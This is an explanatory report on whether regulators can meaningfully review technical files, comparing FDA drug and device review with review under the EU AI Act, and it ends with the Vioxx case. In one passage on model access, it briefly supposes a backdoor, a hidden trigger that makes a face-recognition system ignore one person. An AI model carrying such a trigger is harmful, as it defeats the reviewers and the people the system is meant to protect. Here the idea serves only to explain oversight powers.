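# Can regulators meaningfully review technical files for complex AI systems? The evidence from drug and device review

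## What is a technical file, and what does a reviewer do with it?

A technical file is the set of documents a developer compiles to show that a product meets the legal requirements for sale. Governments ask for such files for products that buyers cannot judge for themselves, such as medicines and medical devices, and the EU AI Act extends the practice to AI systems it classes as high-risk. A reviewer reads the file for a public agency or an authorised private body and advises on whether to approve the product. This process assumes that a trained person working from a file, with a deadline, will notice dangers to people. Drug review is the best place to check that assumption because it has a long record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to judge the safety of new drugs before sale since 1938, and their effectiveness since 1962.

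### Inside the file

For a drug, the technical file is the application. The FDA's *Step 4*, which explains drug review to patients, tells developers to include reports of all studies, from animal experiments to the large final trials, with their data and analyses. They must also include the proposed label, safety updates and information on the potential for abuse. US regulations prescribe the sections, including chemistry and manufacturing, toxicology, how the drug behaves in the human body, clinical data, statistics, and two summaries that pool the evidence, one on effectiveness and one on safety.

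The file also contains patient-level data, the individual records behind each trial's summary tables. If a company reports serious liver injury in 1 percent of patients, a reviewer can use these records to investigate whom the company counted, whom it left out, and what happened to patients who dropped out.

RAPS (2025), the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that applications sometimes run to more than 100,000 pages, and FDA leaders have put the upper end above 500,000, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews*. At two minutes a page, one person working forty-hour weeks would need about 83 weeks to read 100,000 pages. So nobody reads a whole application. A team divides it, and each member decides what to read closely.

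A device file is usually smaller than a drug file and has a different emphasis. For an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a steady rate, the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires the maker to supply a description of the pump and its variants, the label and instructions, design and manufacturing information, evidence that the pump meets each applicable safety requirement, a risk analysis, and test results ranging from bench measurements of flow to clinical evidence. For the risk analysis, engineers list the ways the pump could harm someone, such as air in the line or a sticking key that multiplies the dose. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is and record what they did about it. A reviewer who checks every entry can still miss a hazard that the engineers left out.

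### One application, from submission to decision

Suppose a company plans to submit an application for a new heart drug on 4 January 2027. It would normally meet the FDA at least two months earlier to agree on what a complete application will contain. The company can send minor parts of the application up to 30 days after submission, but not the full report of a final-stage trial.

The FDA then has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. *Good Review Practice* (2025), an FDA staff manual, describes this filing check, in which reviewers from each discipline go through their own sections with a checklist and try to open the datasets in ordinary software. The company gets the chance to correct easily fixed problems, such as a missing form or a broken link. If the company has left out the randomisation details of a trial, or has organised the application so badly that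 nobody can work with it, the agency can refuse to file it.

The manual distinguishes filing issues from review issues. Filing issues are defects that "on their face render an application unreviewable", incomplete or inconsistent with the regulations. Review issues require judgment about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether the trial measured something that matters to patients, or whether the company dealt properly with missing data. The FDA concedes that many problems do not fit neatly into either category, and that the size of a gap often decides how it is classified. A company that disagrees with a refusal can insist on review under protest, but the agency will then generally ask it no questions and read no amendments.

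Once the application is on file, specialists each review part of it, according to the FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*. A medical officer reviews the clinical studies. A statistician checks whether each trial followed its protocol and analysis plan, and runs separate analyses. A toxicologist reads the animal studies for signs of poisoning or harm to a fetus. Other reviewers cover how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and chemists and microbiologists judge the manufacturing, including batch records and shelf life. A project manager keeps the review on schedule.

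The useful work often happens when these people pass questions to one another. According to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived page of an FDA handbook, a medical reviewer may disagree with the company about which patients belong in the analysis and test the claim again on a different group. If the result changes, the reviewer is likely to ask the statistician to reanalyze the data. In the case of the heart drug, the company may have excluded patients who stopped treatment early. If many of them stopped because they fainted, the new analysis would show that.

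Reviewers send the company questions throughout the review. Slides from a 2021 presentation, published by DIA, an association of drug-development professionals, describe a shared list of open issues and structured meetings about them, after which the project manager may send the company a request for information. Around the midpoint of the review, the team also calls the company to report significant problems, major safety concerns and any studies it may require after approval. The FDA and the company meet late in the cycle. Before that meeting, the FDA aims to finish its main reviews, and it sends the company a memorandum on the substantive issues.

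Meanwhile, according to the FDA, inspectors visit clinical sites to look for evidence that someone fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The agency may also inspect the factories. Inspection is the only step that checks the file against something outside it. Without it, a reviewer could do little to detect invented patients beyond noticing that the data looked suspiciously regular.

For difficult cases the agency can convene an advisory committee of outside experts, but the committee's vote does not bind it. In 2021, for example, the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, without its committee's support (Michaeli, Michaeli and colleagues, 2023, *Special FDA designations for drug development*).

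Finally the project manager gathers the reviews and inspection reports into one package, the team makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides. If approval looks likely, the agency and the company negotiate the label. Reviewers who find a danger that does not outweigh the benefit can use the label to narrow the group of patients for whom the company may market the drug, or add a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. They can also require further studies or restrict distribution. If the answer is no, the company receives a letter listing the deficiencies and may try again.

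### The review clocks

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), companies pay for drug review and the FDA accepts target dates in return. The current terms are in the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, a letter the agency drew up after talks with industry and the public. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the agency aims to act on 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months, and 90 percent of priority applications within 6 months, of the end of the 60-day filing check. Counted from submission, this is about 12 and 8 months, the totals that *Investigating the Food and Drug Administration Biotherapeutics Review and Approval Process* (Bonet Olivencia and Sasangohar, 2021) gives for biological drugs. For new versions of existing ingredients, the targets are 10 and 6 months from receipt, including the filing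 check.

Priority review is for drugs that promise a significant improvement in treating a serious condition. Michaeli and colleagues found that 367 of 666 new drugs over two decades, or 55 percent, received it.

For the heart drug, the calendar would look like this.

| Step | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| Company submits the application | 4 January 2027 | 4 January 2027 |
| Latest date for the filing meeting | 18 February 2027 | 3 February 2027 |
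| Filing check ends, review clock starts | 5 March 2027 | 5 March 2027 |
| Letter on early concerns | 19 March 2027 | 19 March 2027 |
| Latest usual date for the late-cycle meeting, if no committee meets | 5 October 2027 | 5 July 2027 |
| Latest planned date for an advisory committee | 5 November 2027 | 25 July 2027 |
| Target date for a decision | 5 January 2028 | 5 September 2027 |
| Target date after an extension | 5 April 2028 | 5 December 2027 |

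The FDA can extend its target date for a decision by three months, once in each review cycle. It may do so when the company submits a major amendment, such as a new clinical study report or a substantial re-analysis, or when the agency discovers that the company failed to list a factory that needs inspection. Except in rare circumstances, the FDA intends to extend the date only when the new information could resolve the deficiencies and lead to approval in the same cycle. It cannot extend the date just because a reviewer wants more time. If a doubt is still unresolved a week before the target date, the agency can refuse approval, approve with conditions, or miss the date.

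The FDA can meet the target by either approving or refusing the drug, and missing it does not put the drug on the market. If the company resubmits after a refusal, the FDA has a new target of two or six months, depending on how much the resubmission contains. These terms run until 30 September 2027. The proposed successor, for 2028 to 2032, is due to reach Congress by 15 January 2027, according to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, a briefing by the law firm Akin.

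### Devices take other routes

The FDA has reviewed medical devices before sale since 1976, under a law that sorts them by risk. The riskiest, such as heart valves, go through premarket approval, the process most like a drug application. The maker must show with its own evidence, usually clinical, that the device is reasonably safe and effective. A much larger number go through 510(k) clearance, where the maker only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate.

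The reviewer therefore compares the new device with its predicate, and a flaw that the two share does not by itself defeat the claim of equivalence. The predicate itself may never have been reviewed. *Improving the Postmarket Surveillance of Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices* recounts that hip implants on sale before 1976 stayed on the market under the new law. Later makers could claim equivalence to a device of that generation.

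The EU assigns this work to notified bodies, which are organisations, often private companies, that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. A conformity assessment establishes whether a product meets the requirements before it is sold. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which audits the manufacturer's quality system. The body also reads the technical file for every device in the highest risk class, but only a sample of files for most medium-risk devices. Makers of most low-risk devices assess their own products, a procedure the AI Act calls internal control, so no outside reviewer has to read the file before sale.

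### What counts as meaningful review

A reviewer can spend months on a file without making anyone safer, so review should count as meaningful only if the reviewer can find a serious problem that is visible in the file or that a competent reader could infer from it, demand whatever is missing, and stop the product or change it. Without the power to refuse a product, even an excellent reader can only comment on it, and an official who has that power but sees only the company's summary tables has little basis for using it.

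The definition leaves out problems that no reader could have found. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one case. Blaming the reviewer when the trial includes no cases would be unfair, and it would suggest closer reading as the remedy when the trial needed more patients.

It also leaves out the check that every document is present. This clerical check is useful because nobody can re-analyse the results without the datasets. But an assessor who confirms that a developer's file has sections on risk and testing and a signature has not yet judged whether the testing was any good.

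By this standard, US drug review has real power to stop a product. Preliminary FDA figures show that 76 percent of priority applications and 68 percent of standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024 were approved in the first review cycle. Many of the refusals, though, concern manufacturing or paperwork rather than a hidden danger. Reviewers also have the power to make demands of companies. It is much harder to establish whether they find the problems a file could reveal, which could plausibly depend on three conditions of their work.

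One factor is time pressure, meaning how close the reviewer is to the deadline and how short the review period was to begin with. Regulators keep looking for ways to shorten that period. In 2025 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, described a plan to take manufacturing plans and other material early and decide within one or two months of receiving the trial results, according to pharmaphorum's *Makary* (2025). Michaeli and colleagues report an association between faster development and review and later safety revisions, but drugs on the fast routes also often rest on smaller and weaker trials, so the association alone doesn't show that faster review causes the revisions.

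Reviewer capacity is the number of qualified people and the hours each can give to a file. In November 2026 the FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs across the whole agency, not just among reviewers, and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Resubmissions also draw on the same people as new applications, as Bonet Olivencia and Sasangohar point out. The FDA still met 8 of its 10 review goals in fiscal year 2025, while those staff were leaving, but meeting deadlines is a poor measure of how closely reviewers read a file.

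The last condition is the submission's structure, meaning its length, its order, and whether it includes patient-level data in a form reviewers can use. The FDA tells patients that its team "thoroughly examines all submitted data". But according to *Optimizing Clinical Study Report Development Through Lean Authoring*, FDA reviewers told Eli Lilly that people often skipped overly long clinical documents or came away confused. The article argues for shorter documents, so this account supports its case. RAPS reported that Makary wanted a page limit. If reviewers do skip overly long documents, they could miss a warning sign even when the company has included it in its application.

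## Which AI systems will have their files reviewed, by whom and when?

The FDA assigns a team of reviewers to every new drug application it accepts. Under the EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, the developer of most stand-alone high-risk AI systems instead checks its own technical file, and nobody outside the company has to read it before sale. Outside review is required only for some biometric systems and for AI inside products, such as medical devices, that already need outside assessment. No developer has to have a file yet, because the first of these rules apply from 2 December 2027.

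### Which systems need a file

An AI system can count as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. Annex I lists existing EU product laws. An AI system that is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the law requires an outside assessment of the product.

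A program that ranks job applicants, a camera system that recognises faces in a crowd, and an infusion pump whose software uses AI to adjust the dose are all high-risk, but the Act treats each of them differently.

Developers have some say over whether the rules apply to them. A developer whose system falls within Annex III may conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The developer must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but nobody has to check the reasoning unless a national authority asks for it. Systems that profile people, such as the ranking program, cannot use this exemption.

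*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose amendments to the Act have been in force since 27 July 2026, reduced the information such a developer has to register and narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists the user, optimises performance or adds convenience now counts as one only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

### What goes into the file

Article 11, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, requires the developer to compile the file before sale and keep it up to date. The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, part of its online edition of the Act. They run to nine parts:

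1. a general description of the system, with its purpose, version and instructions
2. how the developer built and tested it, including design choices, training data, test logs and signed test reports
3. how it performs, including its accuracy for particular groups of people and the harms the developer can foresee
4. why the chosen measures of performance are appropriate
5. the risk management system
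6. changes over the system's life
7. the technical standards the developer applied, or what it did instead
8. the declaration that the system meets the law
9. the plan for monitoring the system after sale

A careful reader could learn a good deal from parts 2 to 4. Suppose the file for the ranking program shows that the developer trained it on ten years of one employer's hiring decisions and measured accuracy as agreement with those decisions. A competent reviewer would ask whether the recruiters had favoured men, because a program that copied their decisions perfectly would score 100 percent even if they had.

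Annex IV requires a description of the data sets, including their origin, how the developer selected and labelled them, and their main characteristics, but not the data themselves. An FDA reviewer receives patient-level data with the application, whereas a reviewer of an AI system starts with the developer's description and has to ask for the data.

Small and medium-sized firms can supply the nine parts in simplified form, on a template that the European Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendments extended this to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized company. Since most EU companies are small or medium-sized, many files could arrive on the template. How much information reviewers lose will depend on how much testing detail the Commission keeps in the template.

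### When the developer is its own reviewer

The ranking program goes through internal control, which has three steps according to *Annex VI* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that maintains an annotated text of the Act. The developer verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical file to judge whether the product complies, and then verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product match the file.

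Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers must use this procedure in all eight areas of Annex III except biometrics. They cannot choose an assessment by a notified body instead. They can hire a private auditor, but the Act gives the auditor's verdict no legal effect. So no outsider has to read the file before sale for software that marks exams, scores loan applicants, or helps officials decide on welfare benefits or asylum claims.

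One argument for internal control is that the developer already has the training data, the model and the engineers who built it, so it can check the system without requesting access. But an employee who finds a serious problem has to persuade an employer that has set a launch date, because the company that wants to sell the product also decides whether to stop it.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law. Before doing so, it has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It may struggle to judge how well internal control prevents harm, because without routine outside review it will have to rely on complaints, reported incidents and whatever files the authorities happen to request.

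### When someone else reads it

For the camera system, the route depends on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A developer who follows them can presume that its system meets the matching legal requirements. If the developer of a biometric system has applied such standards in full, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the developer has applied only part of them, it must go to a notified body. (The Commission can issue its own "common specifications" as a substitute for standards.) Outside review of biometric systems is therefore likely to shrink as the standards improve.

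If a biometric system is intended for use by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

The 2026 amendments also gave a role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office now oversees most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. It is also responsible for any outside assessment these systems need, under the enacted text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Notified bodies will usually review the files on the Commission's behalf, because the Commission must entrust the work to them. These assessments should mostly concern biometric systems, since the Office's remit over systems built on a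 company's own model excludes regulated products such as medical devices.

A notified body picked by the developer has a reason to be easy to work with. The AI Office arrangement changes that incentive. The developer still pays, but it applies to the Commission, which assigns the work and can immediately withdraw it from a body that does it badly.

The infusion pump is assessed under the medical device rules, and the same notified body checks its AI against the Act's requirements in one procedure. The amendments added an assessment of the developer's quality management system for AI, followed by periodic audits. But the medical device rules still set the procedure, so notified bodies presumably still review only a sample of files for medium-risk devices and may never open the file of a particular pump.

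Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied standards, or common specifications, covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The Act's rules on files and assessment do not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains, and the EU is to write similar requirements into the law for each sector. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

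| AI system | Who examines the file before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other Annex III uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards applied in full | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards missing or applied in part | A notified body, or a public authority for police, migration and EU uses | 2 December 2027 |
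| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | The product's notified body, where the product law calls for one | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Whoever the machinery regulation requires | 2 August 2028 |

### What a notified body can demand

The developer of the camera system sends its notified body the technical file, the documents on its quality management system, and a written declaration that it has not lodged the same application with another body. The declaration keeps a company from applying to several reviewers at once and choosing the most lenient. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the reviewer powers that are harder to use the more intrusive they are.

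The notified body's easiest power to use is access to data. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data sets, remotely if appropriate, where this is relevant and "limited to what is necessary" for its task. For the camera system, a reviewer could use the test images to recalculate how often the system misidentifies people of different ages and skin colours, since the developer's overall error rate might hide a much higher rate for some groups.

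The notified body can also require more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests are still unsatisfactory, it must run adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". The FDA can re-analyse a drug trial but cannot repeat one that took four years and 3,000 patients, whereas a notified body could run a recognition system on a new set of photographs in an afternoon. It can therefore make up for a weak test section in an AI system's file, as long as it has people who can design a better test.

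The notified body can access the model itself, including its parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), only if it needs that access to assess compliance and has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. It must give reasons for its request, and laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. A reviewer who suspects a flaw that ordinary tests would miss, such as a hidden trigger that makes the camera system ignore one person, would first have to show that ordinary tests could not settle the question.

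The notified body issues a certificate if the system complies, and otherwise must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the developer must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the developer must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether it needs a new assessment. Auditors can run more tests and visit the premises where the developer designs and tests its systems.

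Formally, a notified body can find problems, demand what is missing and block a product. Annex VII sets no deadline for its decision, so notified bodies have no equivalent of the FDA's review clock. Pressure to finish is more likely to come from the customer, who is paying for the review and waiting to sell the product.

Systems that keep learning after sale are also difficult to review. A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, ordinarily requires a new assessment. But a change does not count as substantial if the developer described it in advance in the technical file. The reviewer therefore has to judge the system's future behaviour from the developer's description of the changes it expects.

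### Reading the file after sale

The first outsider to read the ranking program's file will probably be a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, it can demand the technical file and full access to the data sets where this is relevant and necessary for its work. It can get the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has found that tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents are insufficient. Unlike Annex VII, Article 74 does not mention the trained parameters. That could matter for a neural network, because the code mostly describes how the network runs and contains little information about what it learned.

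National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality or data protection authorities, can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. Where the AI Office is in charge, it can inspect business premises, order a company to give access to its system and explain it, appoint outside experts, and impose fines.

These are strong powers, but Article 74 does not oblige an authority to read any particular file. A job applicant who suspects discrimination can complain, and a developer has to report serious incidents. A complaint or a report could lead an authority to open the file, but by then the program may have ranked thousands of people.

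### Files on general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have to keep a separate technical file and give it to the AI Office on request, so the Office does not automatically receive one for each model. According to the Mishcon de Reya page *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, the file starts with a general description of the model, its intended tasks and the kinds of systems it can go into. The rest covers the model's design, training process and data, computing power and energy use. Developers of the most capable models also include their evaluations and adversarial tests. Those who signed the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice also agreed to send the Office a report on each such model's risks around the time of its release.

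Companies that build on a model get a shorter set of documentation, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which includes the acceptable use policy. If the ranking program runs on another company's language model, that company holds some of the information a reviewer would want. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the program's developer needs to comply. A reviewer who wanted to know how the model was trained could still get only what the supplier had agreed to share.

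Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

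### Who will be ready by 2027 and 2028

Lawmakers postponed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals to the European Union's regulation, the reasons were late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

A developer that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the new date for that system can keep selling the same type and model without a technical file, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that launches its ranking program in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without a file. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

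By 2 August 2025, each member state had to appoint a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which vets and designates notified bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national arrangements, found that a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 member states had not announced their choices and 21 had not submitted a law to put the Act into effect. By 17 June 2026, the date of the Future of Life Institute's latest count, nine states had appointed both authorities, twelve had made partial progress, and six had appointed neither. Germany, home to several of Europe's large testing companies, was among the twelve, and its draft law had not yet passed parliament.

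The number of notified bodies designated under the Act is harder to determine. A testing company applies for designation to the notifying authority of the country where it is based, so companies in the six states with no authority could not have applied in June.

The amendments are meant to make up time by using bodies that already certify products. Where the product law allows it, a testing company can apply once to be designated under both that law and the AI Act. Existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, provided their independence, competence and staffing have already been checked. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The rules for AI in products start six months after that, so the 18-month period mainly helps manufacturers who want a certificate early.

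Under the Act, each reviewing body is designated only for particular kinds of AI. A new list of codes classifies systems by product, biometric use and technology, with separate codes for machine learning on text, images and sound, and for generative AI. A body designated for image recognition would need another code to assess a language model. This should keep reviewers from assessing files they cannot understand, but it also divides a small supply of reviewers into smaller groups.

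The standards were still late when the amendments passed in July 2026. One of them, the draft prEN 18285, is meant to tell notified bodies what evidence to ask for under each requirement and how to run an assessment in phases. VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also tests products, describes it as forthcoming. If the standards for high-risk systems are missing on 2 December 2027 and the Commission has issued no substitute, the maker of the camera system will have to find a notified body at the same time as every other company launching a biometric system in the EU.

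## How much of what later goes wrong could a reviewer have seen?

Notified bodies have barely begun to review AI files, so for now we have to rely on evidence from drug review. Ideally, we would know the detection rate, which is the share of the problems visible in a file that reviewers find. Calculating it would require a full list of the visible problems, including those everyone overlooked, and nobody has one. Researchers instead count post-market safety events, which are withdrawals, new warnings and official safety notices that come after a drug goes on sale.

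A safety event is weak evidence of a reviewer's mistake. Suppose the FDA adds a liver warning to a drug four years after approving it. The reviewer may have overlooked a cluster of abnormal liver tests in the application. But the injury may also have been too rare to show up in the trials. Or the drug may be no worse than its rivals, and a hospital network studied it more closely. A more careful review would have helped only in the first case, but a database of warnings doesn't distinguish between the three.

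### A model of missed problems

Let q be the share of files with a serious problem, v the share of those problems that are visible in the file, and d the detection rate. Reviewers then catch a problem in a share qvd of all files. If the agency never approves a product with a problem it has caught, the share of approved products that still have one is

q(1 − vd) / (1 − qvd)

The top line counts the faulty products that get through, and the bottom line counts everything that gets through.

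Suppose 200 of 1,000 files have a serious problem (q = 0.2), half of those problems are visible, and reviewers find 60 percent of the visible ones. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Reviewers would then catch 60 problems, and the agency would approve the other 940 products, 140 of which have a problem.

| Case | v | d | Problems caught | Products approved | Share of approved products with a problem |
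|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 | 940 | 14.9% |
| Better reviewers | 0.5 | 0.9 | 90 | 910 | 12.1% |
| More revealing files | 0.8 | 0.6 | 96 | 904 | 11.5% |
| Perfect reviewers | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100 | 900 | 11.1% |

Raising detection from 60 to 90 percent would be a large improvement for any group of reviewers, but it lowers the final share by less than three points because half the problems were never in the file. Longer trials or fuller testing, which make more problems visible, lower it slightly more with the same reviewers.

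The formula also explains why nobody can calculate the detection rate from safety events, since it contains v and d only as a product. If half of all problems are visible in the files and reviewers find 60 percent of those, the same number of faulty products stay on sale as when 30 percent are visible and reviewers find them all. An agency should consider improving its reviewers in the first case, but doing so in the second would waste money.

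Surveillance complicates the comparison further, because researchers can count only the problems that surface. If 70 percent of them do, researchers would count safety events for 10.4 percent of approved products in the starting case. Suppose that reviewers improve to 90 percent detection and that, in the same years, better monitoring reveals 90 percent of the remaining problems. Researchers would then count events for 10.9 percent of products, so the record would look slightly worse even though fewer dangerous products had reached patients.

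One assumption is plainly too strict for drugs, because the FDA often answers a known danger with a label warning instead of a refusal.

### How often problems surface

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) tracked, through the end of 2024, all 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. Of these, 130 (23.2 percent) had a safety withdrawal, a new or stronger boxed warning, or a safety notice.

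A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs and require studies after approval. Among drugs approved before it took effect in March 2008, 20.7 percent had an event within five years, compared with 14.4 percent of drugs approved later. The data are consistent with anything from a halving of the rate to no change. For drugs that had an early event, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, which suggests that the FDA was finding or acting on problems faster.

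The share of drugs with later safety problems depends heavily on what researchers count, and none of the figures here is an error rate for reviewers. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) counted only withdrawals in Canada and found 4.2 percent, or 22 of 528 drugs. A team led by Joseph Ross of Yale found safety events for 32 percent of 222 drugs, according to Drug Discovery Trends. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) included any new or more severe warning on the label and found 56.3 percent of 174 drugs.

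Lexchin's Canadian figures are an example of the surveillance problem. Regulators or companies eventually withdrew between 3.9 and 4.4 percent of the drugs in every five-year group of approvals from 1990 to 2009. This steady rate could mean that neither review nor surveillance changed. But reports of adverse reactions rose about ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. If surveillance was catching more problems, review may have become laxer. Lexchin concluded that only Health Canada's internal documents could settle the question.

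More safety problems come to light when a drug is used more widely or studied more closely. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found that drugs with more early prescriptions were more likely to get a boxed warning. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) looked at 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on preliminary evidence, on condition that companies ran further studies. Of the 13 drugs whose studies had to include safety analyses, 12 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have required those analyses for drugs it was already worried about, so some of the gap could reflect the drugs themselves.

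Occasionally, we can infer what was knowable at approval from how soon a problem emerged. Health Canada issued serious warnings about valdecoxib, a painkiller, and sitaxsentan, a drug for high blood pressure, 20 days after approving each. Canadian patients could hardly have revealed the danger that quickly, so the information probably already existed when the agency approved the drugs. By contrast, synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone treatment, was withdrawn over cancer risk 21 years after approval.

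### Could anyone have predicted the warnings?

In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (2017), a study by FDA researchers, Schick, Miller and colleagues examined whether information from the review could have predicted later safety problems. The study covered 219 drugs from an internal database, all submitted from late 1997 onwards and on sale before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received a new boxed warning.

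Neither the number of patients in the trials nor the timing of the review predicted either outcome. Drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval were 3.88 times more likely to get another later, often for an unrelated danger, and drugs with priority review were 3.51 times more likely to get one. Priority drugs treat more serious conditions, and the researchers pointed out that doctors accept more risk in such cases (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials*).

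From this they concluded that the later events were "not discernible during a pre-marketing review" and might be unavoidable with current data. That goes well beyond what they tested, which was easily quantified information such as trial size and type of review. A reviewer also looks at why patients dropped out, which group small imbalances favor, and whether the drug's biology gives a reason to worry, and those measures don't capture any of this.

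The test also had only 11 withdrawals and 30 boxed warnings to explain, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Larger trials reveal more, but companies may also run them when a drug already looks risky, so the two tendencies could cancel out.

Other simple facts may also matter, such as how long patients will take a drug, which a reviewer knows from the start. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of treatments for rare diseases, reports 2.76 times as many safety events in the first five years for drugs approved for long-term use as for other drugs.

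The research on reviewer disagreements is harder to reconcile with the FDA researchers' conclusion. Eadie and colleagues read the review documents for 174 drugs and found at least one disagreement among reviewers for 42 of them, for example over safety or which patients should get the drug. Of those 42, 38.1 percent later had a safety action, compared with 62.1 percent of the rest. The disputed drugs were also more likely to have a boxed warning from the start. Eadie and colleagues suggest that the disagreements led the agency to act early. If so, reviewers were seeing dangers that data on trial sizes would not show. But the disagreements weren't randomly assigned, so the disputed drugs may have differed from the rest in other ways.

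### What the FDA knew about Vioxx

Rofecoxib (Vioxx) is the most instructive single case, partly because lawsuits and Senate hearings made so much of its record public. It was an arthritis painkiller designed to spare the stomach. Ibuprofen and similar drugs block two related enzymes, one of which protects the stomach lining, while rofecoxib blocked only the other, COX-2. Merck applied for approval in November 1998, the FDA granted it in May 1999 after a priority review, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Rofecoxib fits the selection criteria of Schick and colleagues, so it is presumably one of their 11 withdrawals.

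The original application contained a biological reason for concern. Merck had found that the drug reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, which keeps blood platelets from clumping, but did not affect a substance that makes them clump. In theory, this could promote clots. Merck confirmed in its briefing for the FDA's advisers, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), that it had submitted these data with the application.

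The trials also showed a small imbalance in clot-related events. Psaty (2004), an epidemiologist who reviewed the documents for a Senate committee, quoted the FDA medical officer's observation that these events were more frequent on rofecoxib than on placebo in the six-week studies. There were 12 among 1,631 patients on the drug and 1 among 412 on placebo, so the rate was three times as high. This was still a weak signal, because if the drug had no effect, chance alone would put one or none of the 13 events in the placebo group about 23 percent of the time.

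Merck's own analysis of the same application, by contrast, found almost equal rates of serious events in the two groups. It pooled all the placebo-controlled periods of the company's arthritis trials and counted events per year of treatment. The relative risk was 1.06, with a margin of error from 0.34 to 3.23, so the data were compatible with a drug that cut the risk by two-thirds and with one that tripled it.

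| Evidence | What researchers counted | Rofecoxib | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week trials in the application | Patients with a cardiovascular event | 0.74% | 0.24% (placebo) |
| Merck's pooled analysis, 1998 | Serious clot-related events per 100 patient-years | 2.71 | 2.57 (placebo) |
| VIGOR trial, 2000 | Heart attacks per 100 patient-years | 0.74 | 0.15 (naproxen) |
| APPROVe trial, 2004 | Heart attacks and strokes per 100 patient-years | 1.08 | 0.48 (placebo) |

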